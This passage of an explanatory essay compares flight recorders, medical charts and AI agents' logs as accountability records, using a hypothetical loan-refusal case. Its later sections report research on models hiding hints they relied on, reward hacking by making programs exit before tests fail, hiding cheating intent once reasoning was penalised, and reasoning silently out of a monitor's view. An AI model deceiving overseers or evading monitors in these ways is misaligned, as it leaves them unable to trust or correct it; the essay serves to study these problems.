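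The control software generates the recorded reason, whereas a temperature reading comes from a sensor. A secure box preserves the reason but doesn't make it more likely to be true. The box also gives only limited protection against editing. The draft specifies that each record ends in a non-cryptographic *checksum*, a short code calculated from the record's contents. This reveals accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new code to match.

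Data is supposed to flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording never affects the robot's behaviour. But the researchers also hope the box will help a robot answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge in a footnote that a robot would have to read its own box to do this, which would break the one-way rule. The same data can serve both live explanation and later accountability, but the accountability record is safer if the robot has no access to it. A separate program that answers users' questions from a copy of the data might meet both needs.

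### A staged accident

To find out whether such logs help, the same research group stages accidents with volunteers and has other volunteers investigate them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one set in a warehouse. "Paul" wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes, and "Mike" supervises him. The suit's black box recorded 12 values once a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow and signals from sensors on the arm muscles. The two investigators arrived only after the performance and knew nothing about the script except the type of robot involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log.

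The investigators found that they had two accidents to explain. In the first, Paul and Mike had argued and Mike had fallen. Mike said that Paul had used the strength of the suit to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account. But an unscripted fault that day had kept the muscle sensor data out of the log. The investigators concluded, with low confidence, that Paul might not have pushed Mike.

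In the second accident, Paul went back to work unsupervised and a box fell on his face. He said the suit had stopped responding. His manager thought Paul was still upset after the argument and had made a wrong movement. Every value in the log dropped to zero at the moment of the accident, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected it.

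The log supported Paul against a plausible story that blamed him, but investigators still needed the interviews. The log did not show that Paul had ignored his manager's advice to take a break, or that he had broken the safety rules by starting without a supervisor. The row of zeros could have come from a power failure or a broken data connection, and Paul's statement that the suit had frozen gave investigators a reason to think it was a power failure.

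This was one staged event with two investigators, and the researchers had built the recorder themselves. No second team investigated without the log, so the exercise cannot measure how much the log improved the conclusions. A sudden loss of power is also among the easiest causes to find in a list of sensor values. The scuffle was harder to explain because the investigators had to work out what a person had done and intended, much like the fuel cutoff on Air India 171.

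### Where an agent differs from an aircraft

An aircraft has the same switches and control surfaces on every flight, so engineers can list in advance what to record. An agent's next input might be a bank statement, an email from a supplier or an error message in a format nobody has seen before. A designer choosing parameters for the loan agent would probably record the applicant's income, the policy minimum, the credit score and the decision. The log for the plumber's refusal could contain all four, including the €2,083 the agent calculated, without showing that a statement was missing. To catch that, the designer would have had to think of recording the number of statements. An agent's record therefore has to keep the inputs themselves as well as selected measurements of them.

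An agent's trace can also contain an explanation in ordinary sentences, which flight investigators never get from an instrument. For Air India 171, investigators have a brief exchange between two pilots and no account of what either was thinking. The loan agent may have written several paragraphs before the refusal, and these could show the regulator where to look. But an investigator may also stop looking after reading a fluent explanation, even if it misstates how the agent reached its decision.

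Nobody can replay a moment of a flight with the same pilot in the same state of mind. The Indian investigators ran four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had requested, according to The Pioneer, but a simulator reproduces only the aircraft. The bank, however, could rerun its agent from the moment the five statements arrived, add a note that the sixth was missing, and see whether it still divided by six. To do this, the bank would need to have kept the model and all the input it had that morning.

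## What do medical charts show about records written by the person who will be judged?

Doctors and nurses write most of a medical chart themselves, whereas a flight recorder takes its data from instruments. If a patient dies or sues, the chart becomes evidence about the care its authors gave. An agent that logs its own reasons is in much the same position, and so is the loan officer if she types a note explaining why she let the refusal stand.

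A nurse starting the night shift reads the chart to learn that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that the doctor suspects a blood clot, and she can phone the doctor if an entry is unclear. A court may read the same page years later to decide whether the doctor should have ordered a scan that evening, when the doctor no longer remembers the patient.

American insurers also read charts before they pay. As recently as the 1990s, records were mainly meant to document a physician's findings and assessment for future reference, according to *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019). In 1995, the US government began tying payment to documentation, and its rules have shaped what physicians write ever since.

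### A format that asks for reasons

Many charts in the 1960s grouped pages by where they came from, with laboratory results in one place and nurses' notes in another, so a reader had to work out which test belonged to which complaint. In *Medical Records that Guide and Teach (Part I)* (1968), the American physician Lawrence Weed called for a more organised record as one remedy for the frustrations students and doctors faced at every stage of their work.

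Weed's *problem-oriented record* starts with a numbered list of the patient's problems, and each later note belongs to one of them. Each note has four parts: the patient's account, the clinician's observations or measurements, the clinician's conclusions, and the plan. For a patient who is short of breath, the note might contain a complaint of waking at night, a low oxygen reading, a diagnosis of probable heart failure, and an order for a diuretic. A colleague who disagrees with the diagnosis can see which observations led to it. Froom (1977), in *An Integrated Medical Record and Data System for Primary Care*, reported that most medical schools were teaching the format less than ten years after its introduction.

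The loan agent could write its note in the same way, with the five statements as its observation and the six-month average as its conclusion. Both the officer and the regulator could then see the mismatch.

But the format only requires the writer to give a reason. A doctor who prescribed an antibiotic out of habit can write a respectable assessment afterwards, and the note will look the same as one where the assessment came first.

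### Rules for writing and correcting a chart

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has detailed guidance on charts because its reviewers use them to check claims. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, expects clinicians to document care when they provide it (*Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements*, 2024). Any later addition or correction should be clearly and permanently marked, with its date and author identifiable.

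Earlier guidance from CGS Medicare (2016), a contractor that handles claims, also required clinicians to keep all original content. On paper, they had to cross out a mistake with a single line so the words underneath stayed readable. *Entries in Medical Records*, from another contractor, Palmetto GBA, applies the same idea to electronic charts, which must reliably identify the original content, the modified content, and the date and author of each change.

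Each rule has a fairly direct equivalent for an agent's log:

| Charting rule | Purpose | Equivalent for an agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Write at the time | Memory fades, and knowing the outcome can colour it | The software logs each event as it happens, without waiting for the agent to summarise the task |
| Sign and date | Readers can tell who made the entry and who answers for it | Each entry carries a time, the model version and the component that wrote it, and names any person who approved the action |
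| Label late entries | Readers can allow for what the author had learned by then | A retrospective account carries the date on which the agent wrote it and stays separate from the original trace |
| Correct without erasing | Readers can see what people relied on before the correction | A correction is a new entry that points to the old one |
| Keep the original legible | Readers can compare the two versions for themselves | The bank keeps the original data in a form that people can still open after it has replaced the software |

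Medicare has become more lenient when clinicians break these rules. In 2016, reviewers had to disregard an undated or unsigned note in the margin, even if that meant denying the claim. CMS now calls marking amendments a best practice and says that failing to do so should not by itself lead to a denial. Reviewers check the signatures and the whole record for signs that something is false. The current approach seems a better model for an investigator reading an agent's log, because an undated entry is weak evidence but may be the only trace of a step.

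A clinician can also fix some gaps later by signing a statement that an entry is hers. But reviewers will not accept the statement if the entry doesn't exist or if a colleague signs for her. She also cannot use it to backdate a treatment plan that the rules required her to sign before treatment began. By the same standard, the loan officer could confirm in month 14 that she wrote a note on the plumber's file, but her statement could not make up for a missing record of her review.

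### How accurate are the notes?

Charting rules let a reader see when someone wrote an entry and whether anyone changed it, but they cannot ensure that the entry was true. Berdahl and colleagues tested whether doctors' notes were true by comparing them with what the doctors had done. Observers followed nine trainee emergency physicians, all fully licensed, through 180 patient visits at two teaching hospitals. They recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the physical examination. The physicians knew about the observers but believed the researchers were studying how they used their time.

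The researchers checked two parts of the note. One was the *review of systems*, a list of questions about symptoms in different parts of the body, such as the heart, lungs and skin. In the typical note, the physician had documented 14 systems, but the recording supported only five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 755 of 1,961 documented systems, or 38.5%. Much of the gap came from a stock sentence stating that all other systems were negative, which physicians used in 97 of 177 notes. The recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems that physicians listed individually.

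The other part was the physical examination. Observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body-system examinations they could have verified. Another 272 entries contained only phrases such as "respirations unlabored", which a physician can write without doing anything an observer would see.

The unsupported entries were spread unevenly. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers failed to confirm only three of 55 documented examinations of that area, but 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat.

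This affects the chart's two readers differently. A surgeon called to see a patient with stomach pain will mostly look at the abdominal findings, which were fairly reliable. A court may later ask about something that seemed irrelevant that night, such as a throat infection, and would then rely on the least reliable part of the note.

An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a subtle step, and a physician may have gone back to a patient when no observer was there. However, the researchers gave the physicians the benefit of the doubt when a symptom could count towards more than one system. The physicians all came from one training programme.

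Anaesthesia records allow a different comparison, because a machine can measure the same things that a clinician writes down. Reich, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Arterial blood pressure and heart rate discrepancies*, compared blood pressure and heart rate over five-minute intervals in 81 matched pairs of handwritten and computer-generated records from neurosurgery. The handwritten records had lower peaks, higher troughs and less variation, and nearly all the differences were statistically significant. Extreme values appeared more often in the computer records.

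An anaesthetist may have an innocent reason for writing down smoother numbers. Monitors produce false readings, for example when someone bumps a sensor, and a clinician may be right to leave them out. But Reich and colleagues used the median of up to 20 computer readings for each interval, which would already have removed most brief errors. A busy anaesthetist may also fill in several values at once from memory. Whatever the cause, the written record makes the patient look steadier than the monitor did, and an investigator may find no sign in it of a brief drop in blood pressure.

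### Writing with a judge in mind

*Defensive charting* means writing an entry mainly to protect oneself against a complaint, a lawsuit or a refused payment. A doctor might note that she discussed every risk of a drug, or list normal findings for parts of the body unrelated to the visit. Electronic charts make this easy, since a doctor can insert a full set of normal findings with one click or copy yesterday's note into today's. These additions make the note longer, so the next clinician has to search through more text for the one finding that has changed. If the doctor copied an old finding without checking it, the note also misleads a court.

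Berdahl and colleagues recommend that insurers consider removing the financial incentive to write long notes. They could not separately measure how much of the inaccuracy came from that incentive, from templates, from copied text or from fear of lawsuits. The physicians behaved similarly at both hospitals, so the habit may depend more on the physician than on the billing pressure at a particular site.

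Requirements that mean little to the person filling in the form can also produce poor entries. New York State asks emergency clinicians to record the employment status of each patient they admit and, if it applies, how the patient gets to work. Guilherme, Iyeke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Meaningless Use* that this makes clinicians more likely to ignore the question or enter something wrong to finish quickly. A bank could create the same problem by requiring its agent to write "checked for unfair treatment" in every loan file. The phrase would soon appear in all of them, and the regulator would learn little from it, as with "all other systems negative" in a medical chart.

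The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on how people behave when they expect to answer for their decisions. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) summarises their review. People feel accountable when someone is watching, when others can trace an action to them, when they expect to give reasons, or when they expect consequences. These pressures can improve decisions or make them worse, depending on the kind of accountability, the context and the task.

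Timing appears to matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected to justify their views to another participant afterwards, while others believed their answers were anonymous. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others after. The researchers scored the thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A one-sided argument scored 1, and an answer that recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3.

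Among people who wrote before taking a position, those who expected to justify themselves to someone whose views they didn't know scored 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the anonymous group. The first group seemed to anticipate objections and take them into account. The effect reversed among people who had already taken a position. Those who expected to justify themselves to the same kind of listener scored 1.39, compared with 1.64 for the anonymous group, and used their effort to defend that position.

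People who knew the listener's politics had the easier option of moving towards the listener's views. If they had time to think before taking a position, they became more liberal for a liberal listener and more conservative for a conservative one.

The experiment was about political opinions, and average scores were low in every group. A more complex argument is also not always more accurate. Still, the results suggest asking for reasons before the decision is final. If the loan officer has to write hers before the letter goes out, without knowing what a regulator might ask, she has some incentive to look for objections. By month 14, she can no longer change the refusal. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people in this situation put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, which "makes people more extreme and more rigid".

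It also matters whether reviewers judge if someone followed a sound process or if the decision turned out well. Tetlock and Mellers discuss this choice for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Judging analysts by results can punish them for events that nobody could have foreseen. Judging them by process is fairer in that respect, but critics warn that it can become a ritual in which people spend their effort convincing superiors that they were rigorous.

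Chart reviewers largely judge the process of care, so they tend to favor notes that look thorough. Checking some entries against independent evidence, as Berdahl and colleagues did, would make it riskier for clinicians to write unsupported ones. A language model has no career to protect, but training that rewards acceptable-looking reasons could put similar pressure on its stated reasoning.

### The log behind the chart

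An electronic chart usually has an access log, which is written by the software and not by clinicians. It records who opened or changed an entry and when, using the computer's clock and the user's login. The date a doctor types on a note is testimony, and the save time that the software records as a by-product can contradict it.

Winifred Mellor, 73, was a patient of Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester. She died on 11 May 1998, and her computerised record contained a note, dated ten months earlier, that she had complained of chest pains. *Shipman `altered file after killing'* (Herbert, 1999) reports from the trial that a detective had confronted Shipman with evidence that the entry was made on the afternoon of her death, hours before he claimed to have discovered her body. The false history would have made a natural death look plausible. A jury convicted Shipman of murdering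 15 patients, and a public inquiry later found that he had killed at least 215 between 1975 and 1998, according to the Health Foundation's *Shipman inquiry*.

Kelman's *Web of evidence* calls the examination of the computer the only irrefutable evidence at the trial and says that Shipman did not know about the logs. But The Independent reported that Shipman told the jury he had known since August 1993 that an audit trail could detect backdating. If that was true, the log did not deter him. It also did not alert anyone when he entered a false date. Police had closed an earlier investigation into him on 17 April 1998 after finding no substance in another doctor's concerns, and the Shipman Inquiry names Mellor among three patients he killed after that. The log became useful only when someone had reason to compare its times with the dates in the chart.

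The log also could not show why Shipman had backdated an entry. He told the jury that complete, backdated records helped him search for treatments that had worked, and that he knew other doctors who did the same. A late entry can be innocent, so charting rules permit it if the author labels it. The jury could reject Shipman's explanation only with the other evidence about how his patients had died.

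For the plumber's loan, an access log could show that the officer opened the agent's message at 10:14 and closed it eight seconds later, and that somebody added the words "officer checked statements" the day after the regulator's letter arrived. It would not show whether the officer had read the message carefully. The bank would also need further protection, such as cryptography, against an administrator who can edit the log.

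### When software drafts the note

Many clinicians now leave the first draft of a note to an *AI scribe*, software that listens to the visit and writes it up. This could reduce defensive charting, since the writer is no longer the person who will be judged, but evidence from human scribes gives the idea little support. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, observers confirmed 53.6% of documented examinations in visits with a scribe and 52.8% in visits without one. The comparison is rough because all the visits with scribes took place at one of the two hospitals. The physicians could also edit the scribes' notes.

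*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians in California used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts and found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% included something from the conversation that was wrong or misattributed. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the physician had not proposed.

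The physicians assessed their own visits from memory, usually the same day, so they may have missed errors about details they had forgotten. They were also volunteers, and the pilot took place in mid-2024 with software that is now more than two years old. More recent reports still describe mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026) reports that a scribe in a Dutch-language cardiology clinic changed the stomach drug pantoprazole to "plantenzorg" (plant care). Another draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only mentioned a history of cancer.

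Some errors follow from how the software works. *Beyond human ears* (2025) notes that scribes that rely on audio cannot capture body language or visible distress. If a doctor examines a patient in silence, the scribe has nothing to record. The same paper also warns that drafts can document examinations that never took place. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) adds that a draft may keep a statement that the speaker later corrected. If a patient says she takes ten milligrams and then corrects it to five, the note may still say ten.

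These errors can be hard to notice because the drafts read well. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026) compared 18 AI notes with clinicians' notes for the same visits. The AI notes scored higher for quality, at 37.06 out of 40 compared with 34.6. They were better organised and more thorough, but slightly less accurate, at 4.67 out of 5 compared with 4.83. With so few pairs, the difference in accuracy could be chance. A court could still easily take good organisation as a sign that the doctor had been careful.

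Under Medicare's rules, a scribe doesn't have to sign the note. The physician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, much as the bank adopts the agent's reason by copying it into the refusal letter. The amount of checking behind that signature varies widely. Of the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, physicians left 143 unchanged. On average, one physician changed 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. An unedited note may have been correct, since 68% of the assessed drafts had no reported problems, but the signature doesn't show how much of the note the physician read.

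A recording of the visit would let a later reader check both the software and the physician. If the clinic deletes the recording once the physician has signed the note, the court has only that polished note, which may contain errors made by either. The loan agent both makes the decision and drafts the note about it, so the bank has even more reason to keep the account system's original reply.

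## Is a model's stated reasoning a true record of why it acted?

The bank may have kept what the loan agent wrote while it worked on the plumber's application, along with the account system's reply. Suppose the text reads, "Income over six months is €12,500, so €2,083 a month. Minimum is €2,200. Refuse." The regulator would find this useful because it shows the division by six. But the agent may have written reasons that had little to do with its decision, just as doctors sometimes write a chart entry to satisfy a later reader.

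A *counterfactual test* can help show whether the stated reason produced the action. It checks whether the action would have changed if that reason had been absent. If an agent would have refused a loan anyway, the reason it gave probably did not produce the refusal, however sensible it sounds.

### Taking the reason away

The loan agent's stated reason is that €2,083 is below the minimum. To remove that reason, the bank can change the minimum to €2,000 in the logged copy of the policy, leave everything else unchanged and run the agent again from that point. This is a form of *resampling*, or rerunning a model from a chosen point in a logged trace. A model's output varies between runs, so a single rerun proves little. But if the agent refused 98 times out of 100 under the original policy and 3 times out of 100 under the edited one, the stated reason would account for the difference of 95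 percentage points.

The reason would pass the test, even though the refusal was a mistake. The agent did refuse because of the €2,083 figure, which was wrong.

In a second edit, the bank could add a sixth statement with another €2,500 of income. The average would rise to €2,500, and the agent should then grant the loan. The missing statement therefore helped cause the refusal too, but the agent's text does not mention it.

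Because the complaints came from self-employed applicants, the regulator would also want to rerun the case with the plumber in a salaried job and the same five statements. If the agent then divided by five and granted the loan, his occupation would have affected how it handled missing data. Every sentence in the original text could still be accurate, but it would have omitted the factor that mattered most to the inquiry.

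The test can also miss a real reason. Suppose the agent would have refused any applicant with less than six months of account history. Lowering the minimum income would then leave the refusal in place, even though the low income was enough to justify it under the policy. The bank would have to remove the rule on account history first and then test income. The test also covers only the factors that someone thinks to edit. The regulator might change the plumber's occupation and never think of changing his postcode.

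These edits all change the facts the agent receives, but Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning itself. They cut it short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the model's answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts an error into its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. For the plumber's loan, the bank could change "six months" to "five months" in the agent's reasoning and see whether the next figure became €2,500.

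### A warning is easier to get than a true account

An automated monitor reading the agent's text at the time could work even if that text were not a fully faithful record of the agent's reasoning. It needs *monitorability*, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include the system's actions and outputs as well as its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explicitly does not require the reasoning to be completely faithful, and accepts that a model may do some of its thinking without writing it down if the task is not dangerous.

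Suppose the agent writes, "One statement is missing, but I'll use six anyway." A monitor can hold the letter because of that sentence, even if the rest of the text is misleading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures of a model's stated reasoning. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. A text can be easy to follow and lead logically to the answer without describing how the model reached it.

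A monitor that reads 10,000 loan files and catches most of the bad ones is useful even if it misses some. But the regulator has one file and needs to know whether the reasoning recorded in it is misleading, which they can't determine from a good average detection rate.

Admissions in a model's stated reasoning also matter more than omissions. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that models in recent incidents left significant evidence in their reasoning and logs, which made it much easier for people to notice what they had done. Rein nevertheless recommends treating a model's reasoning as untrusted input. Excuses deserve particular caution. In one incident, Anthropic found that a model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

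Candid reasoning does not help an overseer if the monitor fails to react to it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold. Monitoring can fail if the monitor is weak or colludes with the model it watches. An investigator has more time and can later examine a sentence the monitor missed, provided someone kept it.

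### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's accounts of their own thinking. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about position, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements, and that they instead give a plausible reason, often the same one an outsider would guess.

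Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that a verbal report's accuracy depends on what researchers ask and when. People can usually say aloud what they are attending to while they solve a problem, and doing so may slow them down but need not change how they solve it. Immediately afterwards, some of this information is still in memory. If a researcher asks much later, or asks about a cause they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. The shoppers had probably never thought about position, so they had no memory of it.

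The loan agent's text from the morning is closer to thinking aloud, while an account it writes in month 14 is closer to the shoppers' explanations. The agent may be in a worse position than the shoppers, who were present when they made their choices. Unless someone has saved its internal state, it can only read the file as an outsider would. It may still quickly find the division by six, but the regulator should treat its account as an analysis of the file, not a witness's recollection.

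*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. It had probably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning how to add.

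This explanation came after the answer, but another example in the same work shows that reasoning written beforehand can also be unreliable. The researchers gave the model a difficult calculation involving a cosine, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model wrote what looked like a forward calculation, but internally it had started from the suggested answer and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to it. The tracing method captures only part of what happens in a model, and these individual cases don't show how common either problem is.

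### Hints that models used but did not mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured how often models name a factor that changed their answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the result of unauthorised access to a system. When adding a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, the researchers inferred that the hint had influenced the model and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

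In these cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission. The researchers also trained models in settings with a planted shortcut to a high score. The models learned to use the shortcut in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings it appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

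The models in this experiment are long out of date. The hints were also very easy to use, since a model can copy a supplied answer without working anything out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). Its researchers used clues that took several steps to turn into an answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, its text nearly always showed that it had used it.

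The two results are compatible, and they fit the difference Li and colleagues found between hard and easy cases. An agent planning a complicated fraud over dozens of steps might well have to write some of the plan down. But it can divide €12,500 by six without writing anything, and it could also treat an applicant less favourably because of his occupation or name without any written reasoning. Much of what a regulator would look for in a discrimination case is therefore more like the hints used by Chen and colleagues than METR's complicated clues.

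### What models no longer have to write down

METR's result is reassuring only for tasks that are too hard for a model to solve without writing, and by late 2026 there were fewer of those. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and didn't let them write out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model in the tests. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and skill at mathematics problems may not carry over exactly to other work. Still, averaging six months of income takes a person much less than 40 minutes, so a model could probably do it without writing out any steps.

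OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why this is happening. Models first learn to predict text, and lower *perplexity* means they do it better. The paper finds that models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. If the link holds, the improvements that every developer wants also make stated reasoning less necessary.

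A model that could solve a problem without writing out the steps may still write them out. OpenAI therefore calls its measures imperfect proxies, but it expects more intelligent models to become harder to monitor through their stated reasoning.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI thought this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring for now. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* describes the tests behind that view, which gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to think through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when similar instructions applied to its final output. According to 凤凰网, AISI had found by December that newer models were better at leaving specified content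 out of their reasoning, but had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to do this, so the tests don't show how often models do it unprompted.

AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI has also seen monitorability decline in its own tests. According to its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

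This matters for records as well as live monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts working out afterwards what happened in an incident as part of oversight. If the bank replaces its loan agent with a more capable one, the new agent may make fewer mistakes but leave less informative reasoning about each one. A regulator comparing the two agents' files would need to know which model wrote each one, because a test of one model's faithfulness may provide little evidence about another's.

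### How training can spoil the evidence

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the loan agent's supplier let the grader read the agent's reasoning and deduct points whenever the agent ignored missing data. The agent could improve its score by asking for the missing statements, or by no longer mentioning that they were missing. Unless the grader had another way to check, it would score both equally.

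Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the second outcome in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. Their model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail, and it often wrote openly about its plans. For two common cheats, a monitor given the reasoning caught 95% of cases, while one given only the actions caught 60%. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it, so the monitor missed most of the cheating.

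Developers can apply such pressure without meaning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the same parts of a model may produce both its reasoning and its final output, so training the output to look good could also make the reasoning look good. Using a monitor to find and fix flawed training tasks may also apply some pressure over several generations of models, because the remaining flaws are those that models exploited without writing about them. But the paper also says that scoring reasoning might be useful in some cases, because it could teach a model to think more safely or help people supervise work whose results are hard to judge.

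Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that this kind of exposure had happened repeatedly by accident. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company explains that stated reasoning had been visible when its systems calculated rewards. It estimated the share of training episodes affected for each model:

| Model | Training episodes affected |
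|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic had earlier put the figure for Mythos Preview at about 8%. The company also acknowledged that it had found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

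Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader does damage only if the reasoning affects the grade. A reader of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* objected that the affected tasks for Mythos Preview were mostly ones such as office work and computer use, where a grader would assess whether the model finished the task, not its reasoning. Someone replied that graders often apply general rules of conduct too, and that even one focused on the result might mark down a model that wrote about cheating. Damage was therefore possible, but this exchange doesn't establish that it occurred.

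The article suggests a counterfactual test of the grader, in which a developer takes a random sample of episodes, changes only the reasoning, and sees whether the score changes. It estimates that a process to catch most such faults before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview. Anthropic bases this on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. But it saw no evidence that the model's reasoning had become more unfaithful. These findings are compatible because a model may write less about its misbehaviour, which leaves the monitor with less evidence, without giving more false reasons for it.

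People outside Anthropic cannot easily check any of this. In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it does not independently confirm the percentages in the table. It covers a different section of the report from the one with the exposure figures. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

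The bank has even less information, because it didn't train the model behind its loan agent and may never learn whether a grader penalised reasoning about missing data. A regulator who wants to rely on the agent's stated reasoning would have to ask the supplier how the model was trained.

### Rewarding a separate confession

If scoring a model's reasoning makes it less useful as evidence, developers could leave the reasoning unscored and ask for a separate report. OpenAI tried this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025). After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request, OpenAI asked it to write a *confession* that listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and mentioned anything it was unsure about. A grader scored the confession only for honesty, and admitting a failure did not reduce the reward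 for the original answer.

The idea is that a model has little to gain from hiding a shortcut if there is no penalty for admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how often it failed to confess when it did.

Confessions report misbehaviour but don't prevent it. OpenAI found that the model failed to confess mostly because it had not recognised its mistake. The loan agent could write "I was supposed to use six statements and received five" only if it had noticed the gap. If it had just divided the total by the number in its instructions, it might honestly confess to nothing. The grader can also make mistakes, so a model could learn to write confessions that the grader wrongly rates as honest. OpenAI described the work as a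 proof of concept.

A confession is still the agent's own account, given after the decision. But the agent can write it within seconds, before anyone has complained, and the bank can show it to the loan officer before the letter goes out. A confession such as "I received five statements, not six" would be useful to both the officer and the regulator, and both could check it against the account system's reply.

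### When the provider and the reader are opponents

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg (2022) doubt that explanations produced after a decision can work at all when the provider and the reader want different things. They discuss methods such as LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input, like income or age, contributed to a model's decision.

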